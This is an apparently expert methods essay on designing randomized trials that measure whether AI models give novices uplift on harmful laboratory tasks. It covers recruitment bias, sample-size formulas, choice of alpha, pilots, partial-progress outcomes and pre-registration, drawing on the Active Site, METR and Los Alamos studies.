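Training narrows the skill gap between participants and lets readers know the minimum skill they had. It also makes the sample less representative of the untrained public, and a careless course could give away part of the task. Hong and colleagues guarded against this by using exercises with no examples from the study. Their course took four hours per participant, or about 600 participant-hours in total, which is a small part of an eight-week trial. Participants still used AI in different ways afterwards. Over the trial, use in the AI arm ranged from almost nothing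 to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Four in ten participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask about a laboratory problem.

Selecting skilled AI users is the best way to study future uplift. However, they may be hard to find among novices in the subject, and they may be more technically able in general, which would raise the success rate in both arms. They also give up the most if they are assigned to the control arm.

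The Active Site data do not settle the matter. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple rule that more use brings more success. But the amount of text is a poor measure of skill, because someone who is stuck may type more than someone who asked the right question at the start. The interval also includes a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues suggest more intensive training in future trials.

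Researchers should choose their sample based on whether the decision their study will inform depends on present or future uplift. In either case, they should measure participants' AI literacy before randomization, because otherwise readers can't tell which population the result applies to.

### People who will not work without AI

A randomized trial needs participants who will accept assignment to either arm, and such people are becoming harder to find. METR (2026) gives the clearest account of this problem, based on trials of how AI affects the speed of experienced software developers. Those trials measure productivity, but studies of harm are likely to have the same recruitment problem.

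In its first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

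METR considers these figures unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the sample. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

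This bias probably makes the time saved by AI look smaller than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer withholds three of the tasks on which AI helps, the saving across the remaining seven falls to 14%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, though it adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected.

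Researchers studying harm normally set the tasks, so participants cannot withhold the ones where AI would help most, but they can still refuse to take part. If keen AI users decline before randomization, the arms remain comparable but the sample loses the people who might gain most. If they leave after learning that they are in the control arm, the comparison is biased. For example, a control arm of 75 might include 15 keen AI users who would succeed 20% of the time without AI and 60 others who would succeed 5% of the time, for a baseline rate of 8%. If all 15 leave, the control rate falls to 5%. An AI system that gives no help would still have an 8% success rate in its own arm, so it would appear to add three percentage points. If the people who leave are less able than the others, the study will understate the AI system's effect.

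Control participants may also grow more reluctant during a long trial. Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, belief that AI would have helped rose in the internet arm, while belief that AI was helping fell in the AI arm.

Several measures can limit the problem:

- Researchers can ask applicants to accept either arm before randomization, as Hong and colleagues did. They should count those who refuse and, where possible, record their AI literacy, so that readers can see who is missing.
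- They can pay more or run shorter, more intensive sessions, both of which METR is considering. Higher pay costs money, and short sessions rule out long tasks.
- They can promise controls access to the AI system afterwards, which costs little if the system is already available.
- They can give the comparison arm an older model, which asks people to give up less, if the decision concerns an upgrade.

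METR also considered assigning each developer to work either with AI on every task or without it on every task. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, and the study would have less statistical power. Most studies of harm already assign people this way, so they face the same problem of people refusing to take part.

### When an average hides the most able people

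Research on helpful uses of AI usually measures the average gain for typical users. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that safety research focuses instead on the worst case, a determined bad actor. A few very able people can gain a great deal from AI even when the average gain is small.

Suppose one person in 20 is unusually able, and AI raises that group's success rate from 10% to 60%. Everyone else succeeds 2% of the time with or without AI. The overall rate rises only from 2.4% to 4.9%. With 75 people in each arm, the researchers would expect about two successes without AI and four with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. If only one person in 100 were this able, an arm of 75 would include no such person nearly half the time.

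The most direct remedy is to recruit able people on purpose. With 30 of them in each arm, the same effect would produce about three successes without AI and 18 with it. Finding them would be expensive, because at one in 20 the researchers would have to screen about 1,200 applicants to fill 60 places. The result would also apply only to able people. Researchers who want a population average as well can recruit an ordinary sample alongside the able one and, when combining the two, weight the able group at its true share of one in 20.

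The screening test must also select the right people, and nobody yet knows which test would do that. Hong and colleagues found that participants in the internet-only arm who scored higher in nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The pattern in the AI arm was similar but not statistically significant, so there was no sign that the score predicts who gains more from AI. The analysis was exploratory, and more than half of the internet-only arm completed the task, so it is weak evidence about the harder tasks.

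Researchers who want to compare the gains of different groups should name the groups before the trial and plan how many participants each needs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself. A team that cannot recruit that many can decide in advance to report how far the best tenth of each arm progressed. It should report both arms because a striking success with AI proves little if someone in the control arm did equally well. With 75 people in an arm, the best tenth is only seven or eight people, so this comparison can raise a concern but can seldom rule one out.

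## Deciding how many participants are needed

A trial with too few participants can miss a dangerous effect, and one with too many uses money and laboratory time that could have gone to another study. The sample-size calculation takes four inputs: alpha, power, the baseline rate and the smallest effect of concern, which is the least uplift that would change the safety decision. Researchers choose alpha and power, and the people who will make the safety decision should choose the smallest effect of concern. Researchers can only estimate the baseline rate, because it depends on how hard these participants find the task. The Active Site researchers' estimate was almost three times too high.

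### Comparing two success rates

Suppose 5% of novices (p₁) succeed at a task without AI, and a company would hold back its model if AI raised the rate to 25% (p₂), an uplift ratio (U) of 5. If AI does raise it that far, the difference measured in a trial will vary by chance around the true difference of 20 percentage points. The standard error measures how much it varies. With n people in each arm, the standard error is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

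At an alpha of 0.05, with a two-sided test that would also detect a fall in performance, a difference is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 95% of trials to pass that mark, the true difference has to lie another 1.645 standard errors above it, or 3.605 in total. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 3.605 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of people per arm. In general form:

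n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here a is 1.96 for an alpha of 0.05 and 2.807 for 0.005, and b is 0.842 for 80% power, 1.282 for 90% and 1.645 for 95%. In the example, n is 13.0 × 0.235 ÷ 0.04, which rounds up to 77 people per arm. The table gives the number per arm for other cases.

| Success without and with AI | U | Alpha 0.05, 80% power | Alpha 0.05, 95% power | Alpha 0.005, 80% power | Alpha 0.005, 95% power |
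|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2 | 2,316 | 3,834 | 3,928 | 5,847 |
| 5% and 10% | 2 | 432 | 715 | 733 | 1,091 |
| 10% and 20% | 2 | 197 | 325 | 333 | 496 |
| 20% and 40% | 2 | 79 | 130 | 134 | 199 |
| 1% and 5% | 5 | 282 | 467 | 478 | 712 |
| 5% and 25% | 5 | 47 | 77 | 79 | 117 |

The required sample size depends as much on the baseline success rate as on the ratio between the two arms' success rates. At 95% power and an alpha of 0.05, detecting a doubling takes 130 people per arm if 20% of controls succeed, and 3,834 if 1% do. Detecting a fivefold effect from a 1% baseline takes more people than detecting a twofold effect from a 10% baseline. When successes are rare, the number needed per arm is roughly (a + b)² × (U + 1) ÷ [p₁ × (U − 1)²], where p₁ is the baseline rate, U is the ratio, and a and b are the z-scores for the chosen alpha and power. Halving the baseline rate therefore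 roughly doubles the sample needed to detect the same ratio.

The ratio alone also cannot define the smallest effect of concern. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 or more as an example, but a ratio of 5 is impossible if more than 20% of controls succeed. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the internet arm managed the cell-growing task, so the largest possible ratio was 1.8. Writing the target as a pair of rates, such as 5% and 25%, is safer.

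The formula is less reliable when few successes are expected. With 77 people per arm and a 5% baseline, the control arm would have about four. Researchers usually analyse counts this small with Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, and a standard correction for it raises 77 to about 90 and 467 to about 520. A team can check the final number by simulating the trial a few thousand times with the test it plans to use.

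A trial large enough to detect an effect may still estimate its size imprecisely. If 5% of participants succeed in one arm and 25% in the other, a trial with 77 people per arm gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 31 points for the difference, and about 1.8 to 14 for the ratio, U. To estimate the difference to within w, researchers need n = 3.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ w² people per arm, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two arms. With the same success rates, a margin of 5 points (w = 0.05) requires 362 people per arm.

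### Comparing two average scores

Some studies grade a plan or a set of answers, and then the comparison is between average scores. Researchers express the difference as d, which is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The number of people per arm is:

n = 2 × (a + b)² ÷ d²

With an alpha of 0.05 and 80% power, detecting an effect of d = 0.4 takes 99 people per arm, and detecting d = 0.3 takes 175. If participants take a similar test beforehand, adjusting for their scores on it multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the sample. The adjustment helps with graded questions, but it would do little for a laboratory task that every novice would have failed beforehand.

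Most published studies of harmful tasks are too small to detect any but very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine such studies, four of which do not report their sample size. OpenAI's study of research for biological threats had 25 people per condition. That gives 80% power only if the effect size (Cohen's d) is about 0.8, which means the average person with AI would outscore 79% of the controls. An Anthropic study of virus acquisition had eight people per condition, so it would need a d of about 1.5 for the same power.

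The studies that practitioners discussed with Paskov and colleagues, some on harmful uses of AI and some on beneficial ones, ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000. The median was 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. A study of median size, split into two arms of 55, has 80% power to detect a rise in an outcome's rate from 5% to about 23%, but it would usually miss a doubling from 5% to 10%.

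### How the Active Site calculation failed

Hong and colleagues built their estimate from pilot simulations of the three core tasks. They assumed that 53% of the internet arm and 58% of the AI arm would succeed at growing cells, 58.5% and 85.5% at assembling DNA, and 42% and 63% at producing a harmless virus. They also assumed a correlation of 0.4 between success at the first and last of these. The combined rates for completing all three were 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. (The same arithmetic gives 39.4% for the AI arm, which would have raised the requirement by about seven people per arm.)

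Given those rates, a one-sided test with an alpha of 0.05 and 90% power requires about 75 people per arm. A two-sided test would have required about 92, because it tests for a decline as well as an improvement. The researchers aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropout and enrolled 153.

Hong and colleagues had also asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the result. The forecast was 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. The sample size was not based on this forecast, though a reader could easily think it was, because they mention it immediately before saying that the trial "therefore" required about 75 people per arm. A difference between 12% and 27% would have needed about 118 people per arm, and 75 per arm would have given about 75% power.

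Both predictions were far too high. The planning assumptions implied that about 14 people in the internet arm and 31 in the AI arm would complete the core tasks, but only five and four did. Using the internet arm's 6.6% completion rate as the baseline, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would have raised it to about 17%. The trial would have needed about 440 people per arm to have 90% power to detect the smaller effect.

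In the internet arm, 55.3% of participants succeeded at growing cells, close to the assumed 53%. The shortfall came from the DNA and virus tasks. Errors in the assumed rates multiply across a chain of tasks. If two of the three rates are 40% lower than expected, the combined rate falls by nearly two-thirds, from 18.8% to about 7%. A team planning a multi-step outcome should therefore calculate the sample size for several baseline rates, including pessimistic ones. Halving both of Active Site's assumed rates would have raised the required sample from 75 to about 184 participants per arm. If the budget cannot cover the pessimistic case, the team should know before it starts that the trial may be uninformative, and can choose an easier task or a measure that records partial progress.

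A study needs more participants to allow for dropout, because counting people who leave as failures lowers the success rate in both arms. If 16% of participants in the earlier example dropped out, as in the Active Site trial, and were counted as failures, the success rates would fall from 5% and 25% to 4.2% and 21%, and the study would need about 95 participants per arm instead of 77.

### An alpha of 0.05 or 0.005

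Vaccaro and colleagues combine an alpha of 0.05 with at least 95% power because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They take this standard from Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the stricter p-value threshold of 0.005 for novel claims because the field is new, researchers have many choices about how to analyse their data, and an early false positive could set a bad precedent. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also treat the p-value as a continuous measure of evidence, and recommend that researchers label results "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of significant or not.

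The two recommendations lead to almost the same sample size for a given effect. As the table shows, detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes 77 people per arm at an alpha of 0.05 with 95% power, and 79 at an alpha of 0.005 with 80% power. The guidelines do not give a power level in their advice on sample size, so the second figure uses the common convention of 80%. Choosing between the recommendations means deciding how to divide the risk of error between missed effects and false alarms.

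The larger difference in sample size comes from the effect each side plans for. Where no earlier results exist, the guidelines suggest planning for a d of 0.3 to 0.4, which takes 167 to 296 people per arm at an alpha of 0.005 and 80% power. On a standard scale for comparing proportions with averages, an effect of that size is like a rise from 5% to between 13% and 17%, considerably smaller than the fivefold effect in Vaccaro and colleagues' example. A d of 0.3 to 0.4 is a sensible default for research on average performance. In a safety study, the planned effect size should depend on the decision the study will inform, since a rise from 5% to 13% might be alarming for one task and tolerable for another.

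A hypothetical set of 1,000 trials illustrates why the choice of alpha matters. Each trial tests a different model with 77 people per arm. In 100 of them the model raises the success rate from 5% to 25%, and in the other 900 it has no effect.

| | Real effects found | Real effects missed | False findings of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 0.05 | 95 | 5 | about 22 |
| Alpha 0.005 | 79 | 21 | about 2 |

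The stricter threshold avoids 20 false alarms but misses 16 more dangerous models. If a false alarm means a few weeks' delay and some extra safeguards, while a miss means releasing a model that makes novices five times as likely to succeed, the looser threshold is clearly better. The case for it is weaker if real effects are rare. If ten of the thousand models were dangerous instead of 100, the stricter threshold would avoid about 22 false alarms and miss only one or two more dangerous models. Even then, one miss could easily be worse than 20 delays.

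The right threshold therefore depends on the claim. For a company deciding whether to add safeguards, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument. For a published claim that AI makes novices more capable in the laboratory, which other researchers and legislators will repeat for years, a threshold of 0.005 is reasonable. A result with a p-value of 0.02 should then be called "suggestive". One trial can serve both purposes if it reports the exact p-value. A team that wants 95% power at the stricter threshold needs 117 people per arm instead of 77, about 50% more.

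If a study tests five independent outcomes at an alpha of 0.05 and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by dividing alpha by the number of tests, which here would raise the sample from 77 to 105 per arm. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks and recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values. Hong and colleagues made no correction across their secondary outcomes, reasoning that each task tested a distinct skill. Choosing a single primary outcome avoids most of this problem at the planning stage, because the team can size the trial for that outcome and treat the others as supporting evidence.

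### Planning to rule uplift out

A non-significant result does not establish that a model adds little to attackers' abilities, which is what the company that makes it often hopes to conclude. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using equivalence testing to check whether the data exclude effects beyond limits that the researchers set in advance. For safety, only the upper limit matters, because researchers don't need to rule out the possibility that AI made would-be attackers less capable.

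Suppose the true success rate is 5% in both arms. The team wants the upper end of its interval to fall below a chosen ratio, with 5% error in that one direction and a 95% chance of succeeding. For small success rates, the calculation works with the logarithm of the ratio:

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 2(1 − p) ÷ [p × (ln U)²]

Excluding a U of 2 (a doubling) takes roughly 860 people per arm, or about 1,030 if the study must also exclude a halving. Excluding a U of 5 takes roughly 160 per arm, but that figure is optimistic because it relies on about eight successes in each arm.

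The number of participants also depends on whether the limit is set in percentage points or as a ratio. Excluding a rise of 5 percentage points takes about 412 people per arm, fewer than half as many as excluding a doubling, even though the two limits are the same if the baseline is exactly 5%. The ratio is harder to estimate precisely because a small error in the control arm's rate changes it a lot. Decision-makers who care about how many more people could succeed should set the limit in percentage points, which also makes the trial cheaper.

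By these figures, none of the small published studies could have shown that a model was safe. A company that can afford only 80 people per arm can look for a fivefold effect, but it should not plan to announce that its model gives no meaningful uplift.

### What a pilot can tell

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the Los Alamos pilot, a small trial run before the main one. Five people in each arm attempted a three-day procedure for making bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, one person with only the internet finished, and three with OpenAI's o1 did. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three with only the internet and four with o1. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein in samples from two of the internet-only finishers and three of the o1 finishers.

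We can infer almost nothing about the size of the uplift from these numbers. With five people per arm, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value below 0.05 only if the arms differ by at least four successes. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which may have reduced the difference between the arms.

The Los Alamos researchers do not think recruiting more participants is the main remedy. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in this field. They would rather record in detail what goes wrong at each stage. For instance, while developing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Participants in the final study complained that o1's long answers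 slowed them down. A success rate would not reveal either problem, and both suggest where a developer could make a model more useful or limit its misuse.

Five people are enough for this kind of discovery. If a problem affects one user in three, the chance of seeing it at least once among five people is 87%. But the argument against hypothesis testing is weaker than the argument for observation. Trials randomize and recruit large groups because people vary, and a small sample makes it harder to separate the effect of AI from that variation. The researchers also say regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. That may be true, but a company deciding whether to release a model does need one.

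Their rule of thumb for the size of the AI group is one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a recent failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, the group would need at least 100 people, so that the study could detect a success that occurs about 1% of the time. They don't explain why the chance of giving up should equal the chance of success. With 100 people, the probability of seeing at least one such success is only 63%, and raising it to 95% takes 299 people. They accept that, other things being equal, a larger study reveals more.

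They recommend a task that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, and suggest making it harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. A harder task reduces the number of participants needed, provided many people with AI can still complete it. Detecting a rise in the completion rate to 25%, with an alpha of 0.05 and 95% power, requires 410 people per arm from a 15% baseline, 77 from 5% and 45 from 1%. If the task is so hard that people with AI fail too, as in the Active Site trial, the trial has little power to detect an effect. A pilot should therefore include people with AI as well as controls.

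A pilot can expose a task that does not work, but it is usually too small to estimate a baseline rate well. If two of ten pilot participants succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Estimating a 10% rate to within 5 points takes about 140 people, nearly as many as in the whole Active Site trial. Pilot estimates of the effect are even less reliable for choosing a sample size. If the Los Alamos first-attempt rates of 20% and 60% were the true rates, 33 people per arm would be enough, but detecting a true rise from 20% to 40% would take 130 per arm.

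Hong and colleagues concluded that realistic baselines may require larger pilots or more time for participants to finish. On the second day of their trial, they had to relax the requirement for moving on from the first task because so few participants had met it. A pilot with a few dozen novices would probably have exposed that problem.

Another option is to recruit in batches and recalculate the sample size partway through, using the success rate of both arms combined. Because nobody compares the arms at that point, this has little effect on the false-positive rate, but the plan has to specify it in advance. Active Site randomized everyone in one batch, so it could not do this. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that AI agents could act as extra pilot participants. This might cheaply reveal ambiguous instructions or loopholes in a task, but not how often human novices will succeed.

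### Teams and repeated tasks

The formulas assume that each result is independent of the others, so in a study of teams, n is the number of teams. If teams of three had the same success rates as individuals, 77 teams per arm would mean 231 people per arm. But teams may succeed more often. If the three members work separately and the team succeeds when any one of them does, success rates of 5% and 25% for individuals become 14% and 58% for teams. The trial then needs 26 teams, or 78 people, per arm, almost the same as the 77 people per arm needed in a study of individuals. Real teams share ideas and mistakes, so the requirement is probably between 26 and 77 teams per arm. Vaccaro and colleagues list one study of planning biological attacks that had only 15 teams, with four to six per condition.

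Researchers sometimes assign whole groups, such as classes, to an arm but measure each person's results individually. The usual adjustment is to multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the group size and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation that comes from differences between groups. With groups of ten and an ICC of 0.1, the required sample size nearly doubles.

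The same formula applies when each person does many tasks. Suppose ten people per arm each answer 40 questions, and differences between people account for a fifth of the variation. Each arm's 400 answers then carry about as much information as 45 answers from 45 different people. A crossover design provides more information, but ten people are still too few to show much about how much the benefit of AI varies from one novice to the next.

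Research on persuasion shows how much data short tasks can produce. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, in which an AI system or a human tried to change the minds of 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The experiments compared AI with human persuaders, so they did not measure uplift as defined here.

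There were far fewer human persuaders than conversations: 56 elite debaters, and only 19 professional canvassers in the experiment on political attitudes. Yet the interval for AI's advantage over the canvassers, 4.3 to 7.5 points, was almost as narrow as the one for the debaters. Each canvasser held about 51 conversations and each debater about 18. Persuaders within a group differed little in effectiveness, with a standard deviation of around 0.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues included both persuader and listener in their statistical model, so it did not treat repeated conversations as independent. They also measured each listener's opinion beforehand, which removed much of the variation.

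Studies of laboratory skills have none of these advantages. A typical conversation lasted about a quarter of an hour, so all 18,978 took fewer than 5,000 hours in total, compared with roughly 22,600 hours of attendance in the Active Site trial. Novices also differ in ability far more than these persuaders differed in effectiveness. A narrow interval based on 19 canvassers from one British firm applies to people like them, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better.

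### Measuring partial progress

When few people finish a task, most of the information in a trial comes from how far the others got. Hong and colleagues placed their milestones fairly late in each task, so they could not distinguish people who had made a good start from people who had hardly begun. The researchers later divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI arm for 21 of them. The 22 results are not independent evidence, because nobody can reach a late step in a task without passing the earlier ones.

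Recording how far each participant gets, rather than only whether they finish, can greatly reduce the sample needed. With a baseline completion rate of 6.6%, detecting an odds ratio of 2 for completion takes about 660 people per arm, at an alpha of 0.05 and 95% power. If researchers record which of five stages each person reached, and participants spread evenly across the stages, a standard formula for ordered outcomes gives about 170 per arm. The smaller number assumes that AI doubles the odds of getting past every stage. If AI helps people start but not finish, the stage measure will show an uplift that completion rates would not.

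That is a serious limitation when the decision concerns completed harm. A team that expects a reasonable number of participants to finish should keep completion as its primary outcome and use the stages as supporting evidence. If almost nobody is likely to finish, it makes sense to choose the stages as the primary outcome before the trial begins, and to ask experts which stages stop real novices. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also recommends dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. Every participant then supplies data on the hardest segment, although the trial no longer shows how many people would have reached it on their own.

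## Registering the plan before the study starts

A pre-registration is a time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analysis, which researchers deposit with a registry before they collect data. It lets readers check that the researchers chose their main outcome measure before they saw the results.

Suppose a team gives novices ten tasks and tests each one for uplift at an alpha of 0.05. If AI makes no difference and the ten results are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team reports only a task that showed uplift, as if that task had been the planned main outcome, its error rate is 40% instead of 5%. Results from the same participants usually correlate, which lowers the error rate, but it stays above 5%.

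In safety research, a company may instead prefer to find no effect. Suppose AI does help on all ten tasks and the study has 80% power on each. The chance that at least one test misses the effect is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so a company that can choose its headline result afterwards will nearly always have a reassuring one to report.

Researchers can analyze even a single task in more than one way. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.059 on the cell-growing task when they counted all 153 participants, and 0.025 when they counted only the 128 who attended nearly every session. Because they had made the full group their main analysis, readers know which figure to give more weight.

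Registries do not judge whether a plan is good. Registration is also weak protection against selective reporting if researchers do not disclose all their outcomes, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out.

### What to fix in advance

The entries below are for an invented trial with 110 people per arm. That is enough to detect a rise from 5% to 25% with 95% power, allowing for dropout and an exact test.

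| Item | Model entry |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | The share of each arm that completes all three tasks by the end of week eight. All other outcomes are secondary. |
| Smallest effect of concern | A rise of 20 percentage points over the internet arm. |
| Success criteria | The numerical pass marks in the appendix. Two scorers who do not know the participant's arm apply them, and a third settles disagreements. |
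| Exclusions | None after randomization. People who leave count as not completing. A supporting analysis omits anyone who attended under 90% of sessions. |
| Stopping rules | Nobody compares the arms before the last session. The safety officer may halt work at any time. If dropout differs by more than 15 points between arms, an independent statistician reviews the trial. |
| Model updates | Participants use one fixed version. If the developer withdraws it, everyone moves to a named successor on the same day, and the team reports how many had finished by then. |
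| Analysis | Two-sided Fisher's exact test at an alpha of 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference in percentage points. |
| Decision | If the upper end of the interval is 20 points or more, the company adds safeguards before release. If it is lower, the company releases the model with its existing safeguards. |

The Active Site result shows why the plan should set the limit before the study starts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion ran from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. A limit of 20 points would have cleared the models, at least for these novices and tasks, but a limit of 5 points would not. Either limit might be reasonable, but someone who sets it after seeing the result can choose the one that gives the conclusion they want. The rule in the table also gives the company a reason to pay for a large enough trial, because a very small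 one produces an interval too wide to clear a model.

Stopping rules matter because each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. A team that tests for uplift at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result has a false-alarm rate of about 14% instead of 5%. Monitoring enrolment, dropout and data quality does not raise this rate. The guidelines recommend setting numerical limits for each of these beforehand and keeping a dated log of every decision.

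A team can freeze the model version or let participants use new versions as they are released. Hong and colleagues defined the AI arm's access by company rather than model version, so participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. This kept participants' access close to that of ordinary users, but the result reflects a changing mix of models. Either policy is defensible if the team commits to it early, because otherwise the team could bring in a stronger model when the first results look disappointing.

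### The protocol and the statistical analysis plan

A registry entry may be only a page or two long, which is too short to describe an eight-week laboratory trial. Medical researchers also write a full protocol, and SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials) lists what it should contain. The list covers practical matters that a registry entry tends to leave out, such as who monitors the data, what part the funders play, who may see the full dataset and how the team will announce amendments. SPIRIT's companion, CONSORT, covers the reporting of results.

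Researchers following the SPIRIT-AI extension specify the AI system's intended use, its input data, how people will interact with it and how the research team will handle updates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says both standards assume a medical setting, a treatment that stays the same and established regulators. The existing frameworks also neglect AI use by people who are not supposed to have it. A team running an uplift study can start from SPIRIT but has to write its own rules for keeping AI out of the control arm.

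The statistical analysis plan describes the calculations in enough detail for another statistician to carry them out. NNUH's *Statistical Analysis Plan* (2026), a procedure for trials at an English hospital trust, calls for the methods to be written down before any formal analysis and for the protocol to name a statistician. Naming someone is an easy precaution that an AI company could copy.

Researchers often finish this plan after the trial has begun. The *DESIGNATION Statistical Analysis Plan* (2025), for a trial comparing two ways of ventilating surgical patients, states that enrolment had already started. Its second version is dated January 2025, although the text still gives 2024 as the planned end of the trial. To judge whether a plan is trustworthy, readers need to know whether the people who wrote it had seen any results by arm, not just when it was dated. The plan should therefore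 record who was blinded and when the blinding ended.

### Ethics review, piloting and forecasts

An ethics board has to approve a study before recruitment and approve any later amendments, so its file is a second dated record of the plan. For uplift studies, the guidelines recommend telling participants that researchers will log their interactions with AI and checking that they have understood the consent form. Participants in the Active Site trial could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. Active Site also obtained approval from a biosafety committee and used trained safety officers to monitor the laboratory throughout.

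Ethics boards mainly protect participants. Under US federal rules, they should not weigh the long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, so a board could approve a trial without asking whether its findings would help an attacker. Someone else has to assess that risk. Hong and colleagues appointed an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorized publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation, but it would be better to keep funders off any board that decides whether to publish results.

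The pilot should come before registration because it usually changes the plan. The guidelines advise asking people to think aloud as they read the instructions, running the whole protocol with people who will not be in the main study, checking that scorers agree, and testing the software that assigns participants to arms. Staff should also attempt every task with the exact supplies participants will receive. Active Site later had to lower two thresholds because of limits on kits and materials, which such a rehearsal might have exposed.

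Forecasts are also worth collecting before anyone knows the results, since people who have seen a result tend to think they expected it. Active Site's forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and the researchers report that the result surprised many experts. Without dated forecasts, critics could have dismissed the result as obvious. A team can show forecasters the exact pass marks, ask how many people out of 100 in each arm will complete the primary outcome, and register the answers. Forecasts are less useful for choosing a sample size because they may overestimate the effect, as Active Site's did. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to do this in social science as well.

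### How the Active Site plan changed

Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted, a public registry, before participants began. They also registered when they would take numbers from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a US government source of public random numbers, to assign people to arms. This stopped anyone from repeating the assignment until it produced a convenient split. They registered the statistical analysis plan separately, after the trial had started but before they learned who was in which arm.

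The researchers made four changes to the original plan, all before unblinding. Because they didn't know which arm a result came from, they couldn't easily steer a change towards one arm, which removes the most serious concern. A blinded change can still alter what the trial measures, and some of these changes altered it more than others.

The least troubling change was to a milestone for partial success in assembling DNA. Before anyone had submitted a sample, the researchers reduced the required quantity to match the capacity of the laboratory kits.

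On the second day, the researchers raised the error permitted for moving on from the first task, measuring small volumes of liquid, from 5% to 10%. From day ten, they let people move on even if they hadn't met that limit. The new rule applied to both arms and did not change the definition of success in the core tasks, so it did not make the comparison unfair. It may have slightly reduced the effect of AI, because people with AI succeeded at the first task after a median of about two days, compared with three for the internet arm, and a stricter rule could have given them extra time on later tasks.

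The researchers also replaced the registered z-test, an approximate method that works badly when successes are rare, with Fisher's exact test. This was sensible for the primary outcome and did not change the conclusion, since the z-test gives a p-value of about 0.64 and Fisher's test gave 0.759. The choice matters more for growing cells, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it. Fisher's test gave 0.059, just above the significance threshold. The z-test gives about 0.04 in its plain form, which would count as significant, and 0.06 with a common correction for small samples. With 95 successes in total, the plain form is not obviously wrong. A plan should name the exact version of the test, because "a one-sided z-test" could mean either form, and the two can lead to different conclusions.

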